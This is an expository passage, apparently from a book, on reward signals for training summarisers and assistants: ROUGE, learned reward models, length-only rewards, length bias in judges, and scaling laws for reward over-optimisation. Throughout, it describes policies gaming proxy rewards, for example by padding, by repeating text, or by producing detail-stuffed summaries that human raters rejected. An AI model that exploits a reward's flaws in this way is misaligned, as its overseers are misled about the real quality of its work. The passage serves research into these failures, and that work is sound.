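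Mixing imitation with the reward kept the model close to ordinary prose as the reward changed it, much as the KL penalty did in later work. This restored readability but did not fix factual errors. The mixed model's summary of the same report describes Jenson Button as someone's team mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is nonsense. Word overlap with the reference does little to discourage such errors.

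Two years later Böhm and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a small learned reward, fitted to the 2,500 rated summaries, that scores a summary against the article without a reference summary. Because they had little data, they left BERT, the pretrained network underneath, unchanged and trained only a small network on top. Fitting to pairwise preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula generally worked better than fitting to the ratings directly. Human raters gave higher ratings to summaries from systems trained on this reward than to those from systems trained on ROUGE.

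### 64,832 comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did the same thing on a much larger scale. They used Reddit posts, to which writers often add a short "TL;DR" summary, and kept those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They trained a supervised model, a reward model and a policy at each of two sizes, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The reward models learned from 64,832 human comparisons between two summaries of the same post.

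Much of the effort went into improving the labelling. In Ziegler and colleagues' earlier project at OpenAI, labellers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought mediocre, and the policy had learned to produce such summaries. This time the researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements before writing instructions for the labellers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or agreed too seldom with the researchers did not continue.

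Each labeller first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeller then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The researchers mixed in a shared set of comparisons to track how often labellers agreed with one another, and kept doing some of the comparisons themselves as a check.

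Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of one set of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Most comparisons had a single label. Where three people had labelled the same pair, taking the majority raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team preferred to spend its money on labelling more pairs.

### The policies against the human summaries

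The researchers then trained policies on the reward model's scores with PPO, using the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with the TL;DRs that the Reddit users had written. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summary to the human one 61% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's about 70% of the time. The figure for a supervised model of about 12 billion parameters, trained without human feedback, was 43%. Labellers also rated overall quality on a seven-point scale, and gave the top score to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users' own.

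These TL;DRs are a modest standard, since Reddit users dash them off for free, and OpenAI makes the same point when it warns against calling the models' summaries human-level. The models' summaries also contained inaccuracies. But the comparison matters for ROUGE wherever the references come from. A summary gets a perfect ROUGE-L score by being identical to the reference, so a policy that fully maximised ROUGE-L would reproduce the reference and win half of its comparisons with it. To win more than half, a policy must depart from the reference in ways people like, which lowers its ROUGE score.

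### Which numbers predict what people choose

When labellers compared two summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one they preferred about 57% of the time. When both summaries came from policies trained on human preferences, this fell to about 50%, which is chance level. The most likely reason is that closeness to the reference no longer indicates quality once the policy usually writes better summaries than the reference author did.

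Stiennon and colleagues also tested other statistics, including the log probability of the summary under a supervised model, which is high when the text resembles that model's output. On pairs of summaries from the preference-trained policies, it matched labellers' choices no more than 50% of the time, and using a larger supervised model did not reliably help. The learned reward models still matched labellers' choices about 62% of the time on such pairs. They also predicted those choices better than the summary's length or the amount of text it copied from the post did.

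A reward model might do well here just by learning patterns specific to Reddit summaries. The researchers therefore tested their reward models on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, for which the training data included no human comparisons. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time and the larger one 66.5%. Two labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

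The near-tie is impressive, but as with Ouyang and colleagues' labellers, a predictor's highest possible accuracy can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other. Here the maximum could be anywhere from 66.9%, if labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, to about 79%, if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

### Altered summaries

Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't show what a reward model responds to, so the researchers also built pairs in which one summary was an altered copy of the other.

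In one set, they swapped the roles of the people in a human-written summary, so that the girlfriend's complaint about the boyfriend became his complaint about her. This reverses the meaning but leaves the words and the character count almost the same. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher about 93% of the time, and the larger one about 97%. In another set, they took three sentences from a news article and shuffled them. The larger reward model preferred the original order roughly three times in four, and the smaller one less often. Shuffling doesn't change the length or the set of words used, so these can't explain the preference.

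For the third set, labellers made small edits to improve summaries. Other people preferred the edited version about 84% of the time. The smaller reward model preferred it 79.4% of the time, and the larger one 82.8%.

The reward model agreed with people less often on edits that shortened the summary. People preferred the shortened version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Maximising a score that sometimes favours the padded version gives a policy some incentive to leave padding in, and the policies did end up writing summaries close to the maximum length.

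### Separating length from quality

Both the reward model and the labellers favoured longer summaries. Labellers liked them because, within a limit of 48 tokens, a longer summary can cover more of the post. This raises the question of how much of the policy's 70% win rate was due to length.

To find out, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. It predicts which summary a person prefers from two things: which policies wrote the two summaries, and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. One way to write it is

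$$\ln \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \ln \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two policies, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two summaries and $\gamma$ measures how much people favour longer ones. Without the last term this is the Bradley–Terry model, with one strength for each policy. Once the regression is fitted, setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero, and what remains is the estimated win rate for summaries of equal length.

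Controlling for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the human summaries from about 70% to about 65%. In log-odds, the unit of the regression, the win rate fell from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for roughly a quarter of the advantage. If, for illustration, the policy's summaries were 1.3 times as long as the human ones, the fitted $\gamma$ would be about 0.87. A summary twice as long as one from an equally strong policy would then win about 65% of the time.

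The length correction assumes that length has the same effect for every pair of policies. It also removes everything that goes with length, including the extra information a longer summary can hold. It does not predict what a policy would write if it had to be brief, which might be better or worse than shortened versions of its long summaries. The corrected win rate is still far more informative than the raw one, and it is reassuring that most of the gain remains after the correction.

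### Optimising each score and watching people's opinion

A score that predicts people's choices between ordinary summaries fairly well may stop doing so once a process searches for summaries that maximise it. Stiennon and colleagues used a version of that search that takes little compute, called *best-of-N*. The supervised model writes N summaries of a post, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output, with no change to the model's weights. A larger N means stronger optimisation, so one can raise N gradually and ask people at each step how the chosen summaries compare with the human-written ones.

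They did this with ROUGE and with their reward models, including an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about three-quarters as much data. The summaries chosen by ROUGE improved at first, but they stopped improving at a lower N and a substantially lower rate of human preference than with any of the reward models, even the one trained on less data.

ROUGE peaked early in a test that is mild by the standards of reinforcement learning. Best-of-N can make any output at most N times as likely as it was under the supervised model, because an output has to turn up among the N samples before it can win. If no two samples tie, the KL divergence from the supervised model is

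$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 0.2 for N = 2 and only 3.2 for N = 64. Text that the supervised model would almost never write stays out of reach. Reinforcement learning has no such limit except the KL penalty, and in Paulus and colleagues' experiment, where ROUGE was the only objective, the policy found the broken sentences.

The learned reward models also failed when optimised too hard. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more as the predicted reward rose. With heavier optimisation, the predicted reward kept rising while labellers' opinion of the summaries fell, until the two were anti-correlated. OpenAI puts the best point at roughly the predicted reward of the 99th percentile of the human summaries, about where one would expect the reward model to run out of examples to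 learn from.

One of OpenAI's samples shows the effect of over-optimising against the reward model. In the original post, an athletic 28-year-old asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest" and ends in obscenities about a policy that the post never mentions. It is the longest of the three summaries that OpenAI prints, and it is full of apparent details. The reward model presumably learned that detailed summaries tend to be better, which is true of summaries written by people and supervised models.

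The learned reward model and ROUGE share a weakness, and the learned model is better only in degree. It agrees with people more often, keeps agreeing with them after the policy improves, and can be optimised for longer before quality falls. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy alone took about 320 GPU-days, on top of the wages of 80 contractors, whereas ROUGE costs almost nothing once the references exist.

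### What summarisers train on now

ROUGE is no longer the standard training signal for summaries, though researchers still report it as a test score. Learned reward models replaced it first. More recently, many projects have used a general language model as the judge, given written instructions instead of being trained to score summaries. In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026), the judge is a frozen copy of the model being trained. It scores each summary separately for relevance, factual consistency, fluency and coherence. If the program can't extract a summary from a completion, the completion scores 0 and isn't sent to the judge.

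*SUMONE* (2026) uses a judge more indirectly. A second, frozen model tries to reconstruct hidden blocks of the original text from the summary, and the judge rates how much of each block the model recovered and how much of its reconstruction the original supports. The reward is that rating minus a penalty proportional to the summary's length, because otherwise the best summary would keep nearly everything. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a judge's own preferences, such as one for verbosity, also affect the reward.

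Length formulas therefore survive as one term among several. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a model with half a billion parameters to summarise several documents at once. Their main reward compares the topics of the summary with the topics of the sources. In early trials the summaries grew to as much as five times the intended length, so they added

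$$r = e^{-|n - t|/t}$$

where $n$ is the summary's length in tokens and $t$ is the intended length. A summary of the right length scores 1 and one five times too long scores 0.02. They also tried ROUGE as an additional reward and got their strongest results with it. Some of the metrics behind that result were ROUGE scores, however, and a model trained on ROUGE should be expected to do well on those. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) found just this pattern on spoken question answering. Training on any one of several overlap measures gave the best result on that measure, usually at the cost of the others.

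The strongest evidence for word overlap comes from outside summarisation. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used 889 prompts from a public site where users compare chatbots' answers. It scored each answer against five references written by language models, using BLEU, a machine translation metric related to ROUGE. BLEU matched the users' choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a learned reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

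They then trained models with GRPO on BLEU alone. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, nearly matching the 45.9 it reached with the learned reward model. Human evaluators found the two kinds of trained model equally good. Random rewards, used as a control, raised the average only to 35.3.

The quality of the references probably explains most of the apparent conflict with the earlier experiments. With a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU matched users' choices more than 72% of the time. With one from a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, it matched them 60.9% of the time, which is worse than choosing the longer answer. Overlap is informative as long as the reference is clearly better than the answers being compared. Stiennon and colleagues' policies already wrote better summaries than their references,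 and ROUGE did no better than chance on those summaries.

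## Training on length alone

BLEU came close to a learned reward model when strong models had written the references. Length needs no references, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) had tested it as a reward earlier, in *A Long Way to Go*. They ran the same reinforcement learning with learned reward models and with a one-line formula that depends only on the length of the output. Simulated judges preferred both kinds of trained policy to the supervised model, at nearly the same rates. The paper came out in October 2023, and a revised version for the COLM 2024 conference followed in July 2024.

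### Three datasets and twelve judges

The experiments used three public sets of preference comparisons, and the labels in each come from a different source.

| Dataset | Task | Comparisons | What decided the preferred output | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Long answers to open questions | 19,600 | A person's choice | 169 tokens |
| Stack | Technical questions from StackExchange | 100,000 | The number of upvotes | 236 tokens |
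| RLCD | Conversations with an assistant | 40,000 | The prompt that produced each output | 45 tokens |

Only WebGPT contains people's direct choices between two outputs. In RLCD, a language model wrote both outputs, one of them with an added instruction such as "be unhelpful", and that output automatically counts as the worse one. A reward model trained on RLCD therefore learns to tell which instruction produced a text.

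For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, starting from Llama-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The policies also started from Llama-7B, after supervised fine-tuning. PPO then ran for 150 to 200 steps with $\beta$ at 0.04, and runs of up to 400 steps generally brought no improvement. Training one policy took about 32 GPU-hours.

The judges were twelve simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-003) with various prompts. They compared the outputs of two policies on 500 held-out prompts per dataset, and a policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it won. The method comes from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), where the simulated panel agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as a further crowdworker did (66%).

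### The length reward

The formula is

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $\text{len}(y)$ is the number of tokens in the output and $L$ is a target, set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With $L = 156$, an output of 118 tokens is 0.76 of the target length and scores 0.76. An output of 230 tokens is 1.47 times the target, so it overshoots by 0.47 and scores 0.53. The maximum of 1 comes at exactly 156 tokens, and the score falls to 0 for an empty output or one of 312 tokens.

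This is the corrected TRL quick-start reward on a different scale, with a target the length of a long paragraph. It counts tokens instead of characters, which removes the incentive that probably led Mukherjee's model to write digits.

The formula has no fitted weights, but Singhal and colleagues chose the targets by hand, looking for values that lengthened the outputs without making them too long. Some human judgement about what a good answer looks like therefore enters through $L$. On WebGPT the target was also the limit on output length during training. No output could overshoot it, so in training the reward simply rose in proportion to length. The limit at test time was 256 tokens. (The first version of the paper gives the Stack target as 200. The trained policy's average of 252 tokens fits 250 much better.)

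### Results against the supervised model

The table gives each policy's win rate against the supervised model, with its average output length in tokens in brackets.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO on the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
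| PPO on the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 supervised outputs | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, a win rate varies by about two points in either direction by chance, so the one- or two-point gaps between the learned reward and the length reward could be noise.

Equal win rates against a third policy don't guarantee that two policies are equally good. In the first version of Singhal and colleagues' paper, the judges also compared the two policies directly, a result the published version omits. The length-trained policy won 48% of comparisons against the policy trained on the learned reward on both WebGPT and RLCD, and 43% on Stack. The 48% figures are consistent with a tie. The Stack figure is about three standard errors below one half, so on technical questions the policy gained something from the learned reward that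 the judges valued and the length formula missed. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, win rates of 59% and 58% against the supervised model would have predicted about 51% in the direct comparison.

### What the KL penalty contributed

Training on length must have changed the text in some way besides making it longer, because picking the longest of several supervised outputs did not always do as well. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-trained policy won 56% with only 118 tokens. The pattern was the same on RLCD. On Stack, picking the longest output did as well as training, with 57%.

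Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty keeps the text readable when the length reward pushes the model to write more. Repetitive strings incur a large penalty because the supervised model would rarely write them, so adding description may be the way to lengthen an output with the smallest penalty.

Removing the penalty gave results that fit the hypothesis on two datasets. The win rate fell from 64% to 51% on RLCD, where the outputs grew to 163 tokens, and from 56% to 53% on WebGPT. On Stack almost nothing changed, perhaps because the supervised model already wrote close to the length limit and the penalty had little to restrain. The evidence is indirect, since a win rate doesn't show why a judge rejected a text. The researchers also sampled the test outputs with a setting that makes tokens already used less likely to appear again, which would have hidden some of the repetition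 that the hypothesis predicts.

Under the formula for the ideal policy, outputs with equal rewards keep their original proportions. For any given prompt and length, an ideal length-trained policy would therefore write the same mixture of texts as the supervised model. Picking the longest of eight samples would also preserve this mixture. The two methods could then differ only in how long their answers are, yet the shorter answers won more often.

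Part of the explanation may be the spread of lengths, because the longest of eight samples will sometimes run to the 256-token limit, where the length reward is well past its peak. PPO had also clearly not reached the optimum. With $\beta$ at 0.04 and $L$ at 156, if two answers start out equally likely, the one ten tokens closer to the target becomes about five times as likely as the other, so the optimal policy would average near 156 tokens. The trained policy averaged 118. A policy that stops short of the optimum can differ from the supervised model in ways the reward doesn't encourage, for instance by choosing its words less randomly. In the first version of their paper, Singhal and colleagues similarly suggest that the learning dynamics of reinforcement learning may help by themselves.

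The 56% on WebGPT came with only 18 extra tokens, and it isn't certain how much of that result is due to length. A control with random rewards, like the one Chang and colleagues later ran for BLEU, would have tested this directly.

### How much of the reward gain was length

The experiments described so far concern the judges' opinion of the outputs. Singhal and colleagues also examined what the learned reward models had been paying for when their scores rose during ordinary PPO. They sorted the outputs of the supervised model and of the trained policy into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward of the two within each bucket. The *non-length reward gain* is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of outputs in each bucket:

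$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b w_b \left(\bar r_{\text{PPO},\,b} - \bar r_{\text{SFT},\,b}\right)$$

Here $b$ runs over the buckets, $w_b$ is the share of all outputs in bucket $b$, and the two averages are for the trained policy and the supervised model. Dividing by the total reward gain gives the fraction of the gain that didn't come from a shift towards longer outputs.

Suppose there are only two length buckets, short and long. The supervised model writes 80 short outputs with an average reward of 1.0 and 20 long ones with an average of 2.0. After training, the policy writes 20 short outputs averaging 1.1 and 80 long ones averaging 2.1. The overall average rises by 0.7, from 1.2 to 1.9, but the average within each bucket rises by only 0.1. About 14% of the improvement is unrelated to length, and the rest comes from writing long outputs more often.

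| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length buckets | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is based on little data. The supervised outputs averaged 100 tokens and the trained policy's 230, so few buckets held outputs from both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on policies trained with three times the KL penalty, whose outputs stay closer to the original lengths. The share of the gain unrelated to length was then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. The 15% is probably the better estimate for WebGPT, and it still means that most of the gain came from length. On Stack the supervised outputs were already near the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

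Like the length correction that Stiennon et al. applied to summaries, this method attributes to length the effects of any other changes that come with it. One WebGPT prompt asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The supervised model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The policy trained on the learned reward correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then spent more than a hundred words explaining magnetic separation and why the other options were wrong. People would have good reason to prefer the second answer, but much of it is padding, and a comparison within length buckets can't separate the effect of the correct choice from that of the padding.

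### Length inside the reward models

The table compares the pairwise accuracy of the learned reward models with that of a length-only baseline, which always picks the longer output. This comparison helps explain why the reward models gave higher rewards to longer outputs.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only baseline | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Learned reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
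| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets with direct human choices, a reward model with 7 billion parameters was less than six points more accurate than counting tokens. One with 13 billion parameters was only marginally more accurate. The last row gives the correlation between length and reward within sets of eight outputs to the same prompt, averaged over the sets. The average is 0.72, so a straight line fitted to length would account for about half of the variation in a typical set of scores.

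A correlation this high is compatible with data in which the longer output won only 55.7% of the time, because the two numbers measure different things. If a reward model learned only that longer outputs win slightly more often, its scores would depend on length alone, so the correlation could be close to 1. The typical score gap would still be only about $\ln(0.557/0.443)$, or 0.23, which is a very weak preference. Reinforcement learning can still push the policy toward longer outputs, because the preference is consistent and the policy can follow it in every output it writes.

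To study individual comparisons, Singhal and colleagues then trained each reward model for five passes through the data. On every pass but the first, they recorded the margin, which is the score of the preferred output minus the score of the rejected one. A large positive margin means the model was confidently right, and a large negative one means it was confidently wrong. Most margins stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from those comparisons. The researchers grouped the comparisons by margin and calculated how often the preferred output in each group was the longer one. This share rose steadily with the margin, from a minority where the models were confidently wrong to a majority where they were confidently right.

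This pattern appears if the score is 0.01 times the length in tokens. Two outputs that differ by 5 tokens then get a margin of 0.05 or −0.05, while two that differ by 100 get +1 if people chose the longer output and −1 if they chose the shorter. Both extremes therefore consist of pairs with large differences in length, and the confident errors are the pairs in which people chose a much shorter output.

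During fitting, these errors strongly push the weight on length down, but the confident correct predictions push it up, and there are more of them. The weight settles where the two balance, and it is positive as long as longer outputs win more often than they lose.

### Balancing the data

Removing the imbalance is an obvious remedy. Singhal and colleagues grouped the comparisons by the difference in length between the two outputs and discarded some until, for example, the preferred output was 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. They also tried *random pairing*, which adds comparisons that mark a prompt's own rejected answer as preferred over an answer to some other prompt. These extra examples reward relevance to the prompt, which a length formula can't measure. Each table cell gives pairwise accuracy, then correlation with length.

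| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length and nearly all the accuracy, so the researchers didn't train a policy on that reward model. Balancing hardly changed the correlation on RLCD. One possible reason is that outputs written under the helpful instruction are longer and also differ in tone, so a model that scores tone still favours length.

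On Stack, the policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 203 for the supervised model and 257 for the standard policy. The judges preferred its outputs to the standard policy's 57% of the time, even though the balanced reward model was eight points less accurate than the standard one on held-out comparisons. Some of the standard model's accuracy came from the length cue, which helps predict choices between existing answers but does harm once a policy exploits it. On RLCD, the policy trained on the balanced reward model also wrote shorter outputs, but the judges preferred them to the standard policy's only 44% of the time.

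Random pairing lowered the correlation with length without reducing accuracy. On Stack, the policy trained with random pairing beat the standard policy 58% of the time at almost the same length. On WebGPT, the policy trained this way tied with the standard one, winning 49% of the time, with outputs of 139 tokens instead of 230.

Changes to the training algorithm helped less. Singhal and colleagues tried strengthening the KL penalty, penalizing length, dropping long outputs from the updates, and rescaling rewards by their recent mean and spread. Every policy that trained successfully still wrote longer outputs than the supervised model and reached a lower reward than standard PPO. With the length penalty, the reward did not rise at all on WebGPT and Stack. Rescaling worked best on WebGPT, where the policy wrote 128 tokens, roughly 100 fewer than the standard policy, and won 49% of its comparisons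 with it, so the judges showed almost no preference for the longer outputs.

### How far the match carries

Dubois and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred the longer of two outputs 62% of the time, and the simulated judges did so 64% of the time. Their 7-billion-parameter policy trained on human comparisons had a higher win rate with crowdworkers than ChatGPT, 55% compared with 53%, probably because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters.

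A single judge can be far more sensitive to length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), a version of GPT-4 compared a model's ordinary answers with those it gave when prompted for a particular level of detail. The prompted answers won 22.9% of the time when the prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. A correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

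Correcting for length can also go too far. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), people preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the reference answers only 10.8% of the time. The GPT-4 judge's figure was 16.0% before length correction and 35.2% after. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people. Of the twelve text features they measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. People also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. Human evaluators would therefore probably have favoured longer answers too, whether or not they were better.

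The judges' preference for longer answers explains only some of the results. It explains the Stack table well, where every method that produced about 250 tokens won between 57% and 59%. It doesn't explain why a policy that wrote 118 tokens beat the supervised model on WebGPT while samples of 141 tokens did not, or why the judges preferred the balanced Stack policy, whose answers were over 100 tokens shorter. The results of a replication would also depend on the choice of judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 and 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

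The quality of the preference data is a bigger limit on what the match proves, because the length formula tied with learned rewards that were themselves weak. On WebGPT, the learned reward model was wrong on more than a third of held-out comparisons, so a policy that followed it had little to learn besides length. On RLCD, the 80% accuracy measures how well the model recognises an instruction, not whether it can rank two answers that are both meant to help. Noisy labels make this worse because noise hides subtle differences between answers sooner than it hides a cue as simple as length. With more carefully collected labels, Stiennon and colleagues got gains that mostly remained after correcting for length. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to the larger private datasets behind commercial models.

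These results also may not carry over to other goals. A reward model that the researchers trained on harmlessness comparisons correlated with length at about −0.3, presumably because a short refusal is often the safest answer, and PPO on that reward didn't lengthen the outputs. The policies were small by current standards and the runs were short. With longer training, a length-only reward may stop matching a learned one. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) found that a length-only reward stopped helping after 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then did harm.

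*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on maths solutions. An older model picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise, while four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. Reinforcement learning on learned rewards can still lengthen answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on one benchmark. A version that controls for length raised the model's score on the same benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens.

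## A hand-built reward made from several statistics

When Kim and Seo's length-only reward began to do harm, they added other statistics to it until the trained policy kept improving for 5,000 steps. They wanted to learn what a good reward model responds to, so they built a formula whose parts anyone can read. If training on the formula also raises the reward model's score, the parts probably cover much of what that model rewards.

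Kim and Seo needed to measure quality at many points during training. Paying people to compare outputs at each point would have been expensive, so they used a strong reward model as the judge.

### A reward model as the judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) developed this method at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the ground truth, calling it the *gold* model. It labelled the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the outputs with the gold model. Gold scores are easy to compute, so they could track quality throughout a run.

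As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two short formulas fitted the gold curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, $b$ sets how fast the damage grows, and both differ between optimisation methods. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

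Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. One sample shows over-optimisation on the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy's best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Its best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. A gold model is a stand-in for human judgement and has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues also point out that the method can't detect cases where labellers choose something other than what they really want.

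The method is still in use. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs and fitted proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gain in gold reward that a proxy can support grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once $K$ passes $\ln M$ (up to a constant), more drift brings no further gain and may do harm. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only $\ln 10$, or 2.3.

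### The features

The gold model in Kim and Seo's experiments was Starling-RM-34B, a strong open reward model at the time. According to its documentation, *Starling-RM-34B* by Zhu, Frick and colleagues, it was trained on GPT-4's preferences and so probably gives longer responses higher scores, which would favour a length reward in these experiments.

The starting formula was the number of words in the reply divided by 100. Unlike the length reward of Singhal and colleagues, it has no target, so a 600-word reply scores twice as high as a 300-word one. In early trials the policy raised this score by repeating itself.

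To stop the repetition, Kim and Seo multiplied the length score by the share of three-word sequences in the reply that are distinct. A 100-word text in which no three-word sequence repeats has 98 such sequences, all distinct, so it scores 1.00 × 98/98 = 1.00. Two copies of the text in a row double the length score to 2.00, but only 100 of the 198 sequences are distinct (the original 98 and two that span the join), so the score is 2.00 × 100/198, or about 1.01. Three copies score about 1.007. Without the extra factor, the three texts would have scored 1, 2 and 3.

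The same arithmetic exposes what the factor leaves open. For a reply of $n$ words with $u$ distinct three-word sequences, the product is

$$\frac{n}{100} \times \frac{u}{n-2} \approx \frac{u}{100}$$

so the policy is in effect paid for each new three-word sequence, whatever it means. A hundred words picked at random from a dictionary also score about 1.00, and so does a fluent paragraph on the wrong subject.

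The next factor lowers the score of off-topic replies. Contriever, a neural network built for searching documents, turns a text into a list of numbers such that texts on similar topics get similar lists. Kim and Seo multiplied the score by the similarity between the question's list and the reply's. Suppose a 200-word reply has a similarity of 0.8 to the question, and the policy could add 100 off-topic words that reduce the similarity to 0.5. The short version scores 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the long one 3.0 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the digression now lowers the score.

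Even a relevant reply can be too long if the question has a short answer. Kim and Seo therefore had GPT-4 sort about 120,000 prompts into open-ended ones, such as "How can I make a good first impression?", and closed ones, such as "How many movies are in the Fast and Furious franchise?" Open-ended prompts keep the three-part product. For closed ones, the length and the similarity to the question drop out, and the score depends on how similar the reply is to a reference answer:

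$$r = \begin{cases} \text{length} \times \text{distinctness} \times \text{relevance to the question} & \text{if open-ended} \\ \text{distinctness} \times F(\text{similarity to the reference}) & \text{if closed} \end{cases}$$

$F$ is a linear rescaling that puts the closed scores in the same range as the length scores. In the library examples about Australia's capital, "The capital is Canberra." and "The capital is Sydney." both score 0.04 on length times distinctness, and both are clearly about the question. Only the comparison with a reference answer could give them different scores.

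Multiplying the factors worked a little better than adding them. In a sum, a very long reply can make up for low relevance, whereas in a product a low factor shrinks the whole reward.

### Results over 5,000 steps

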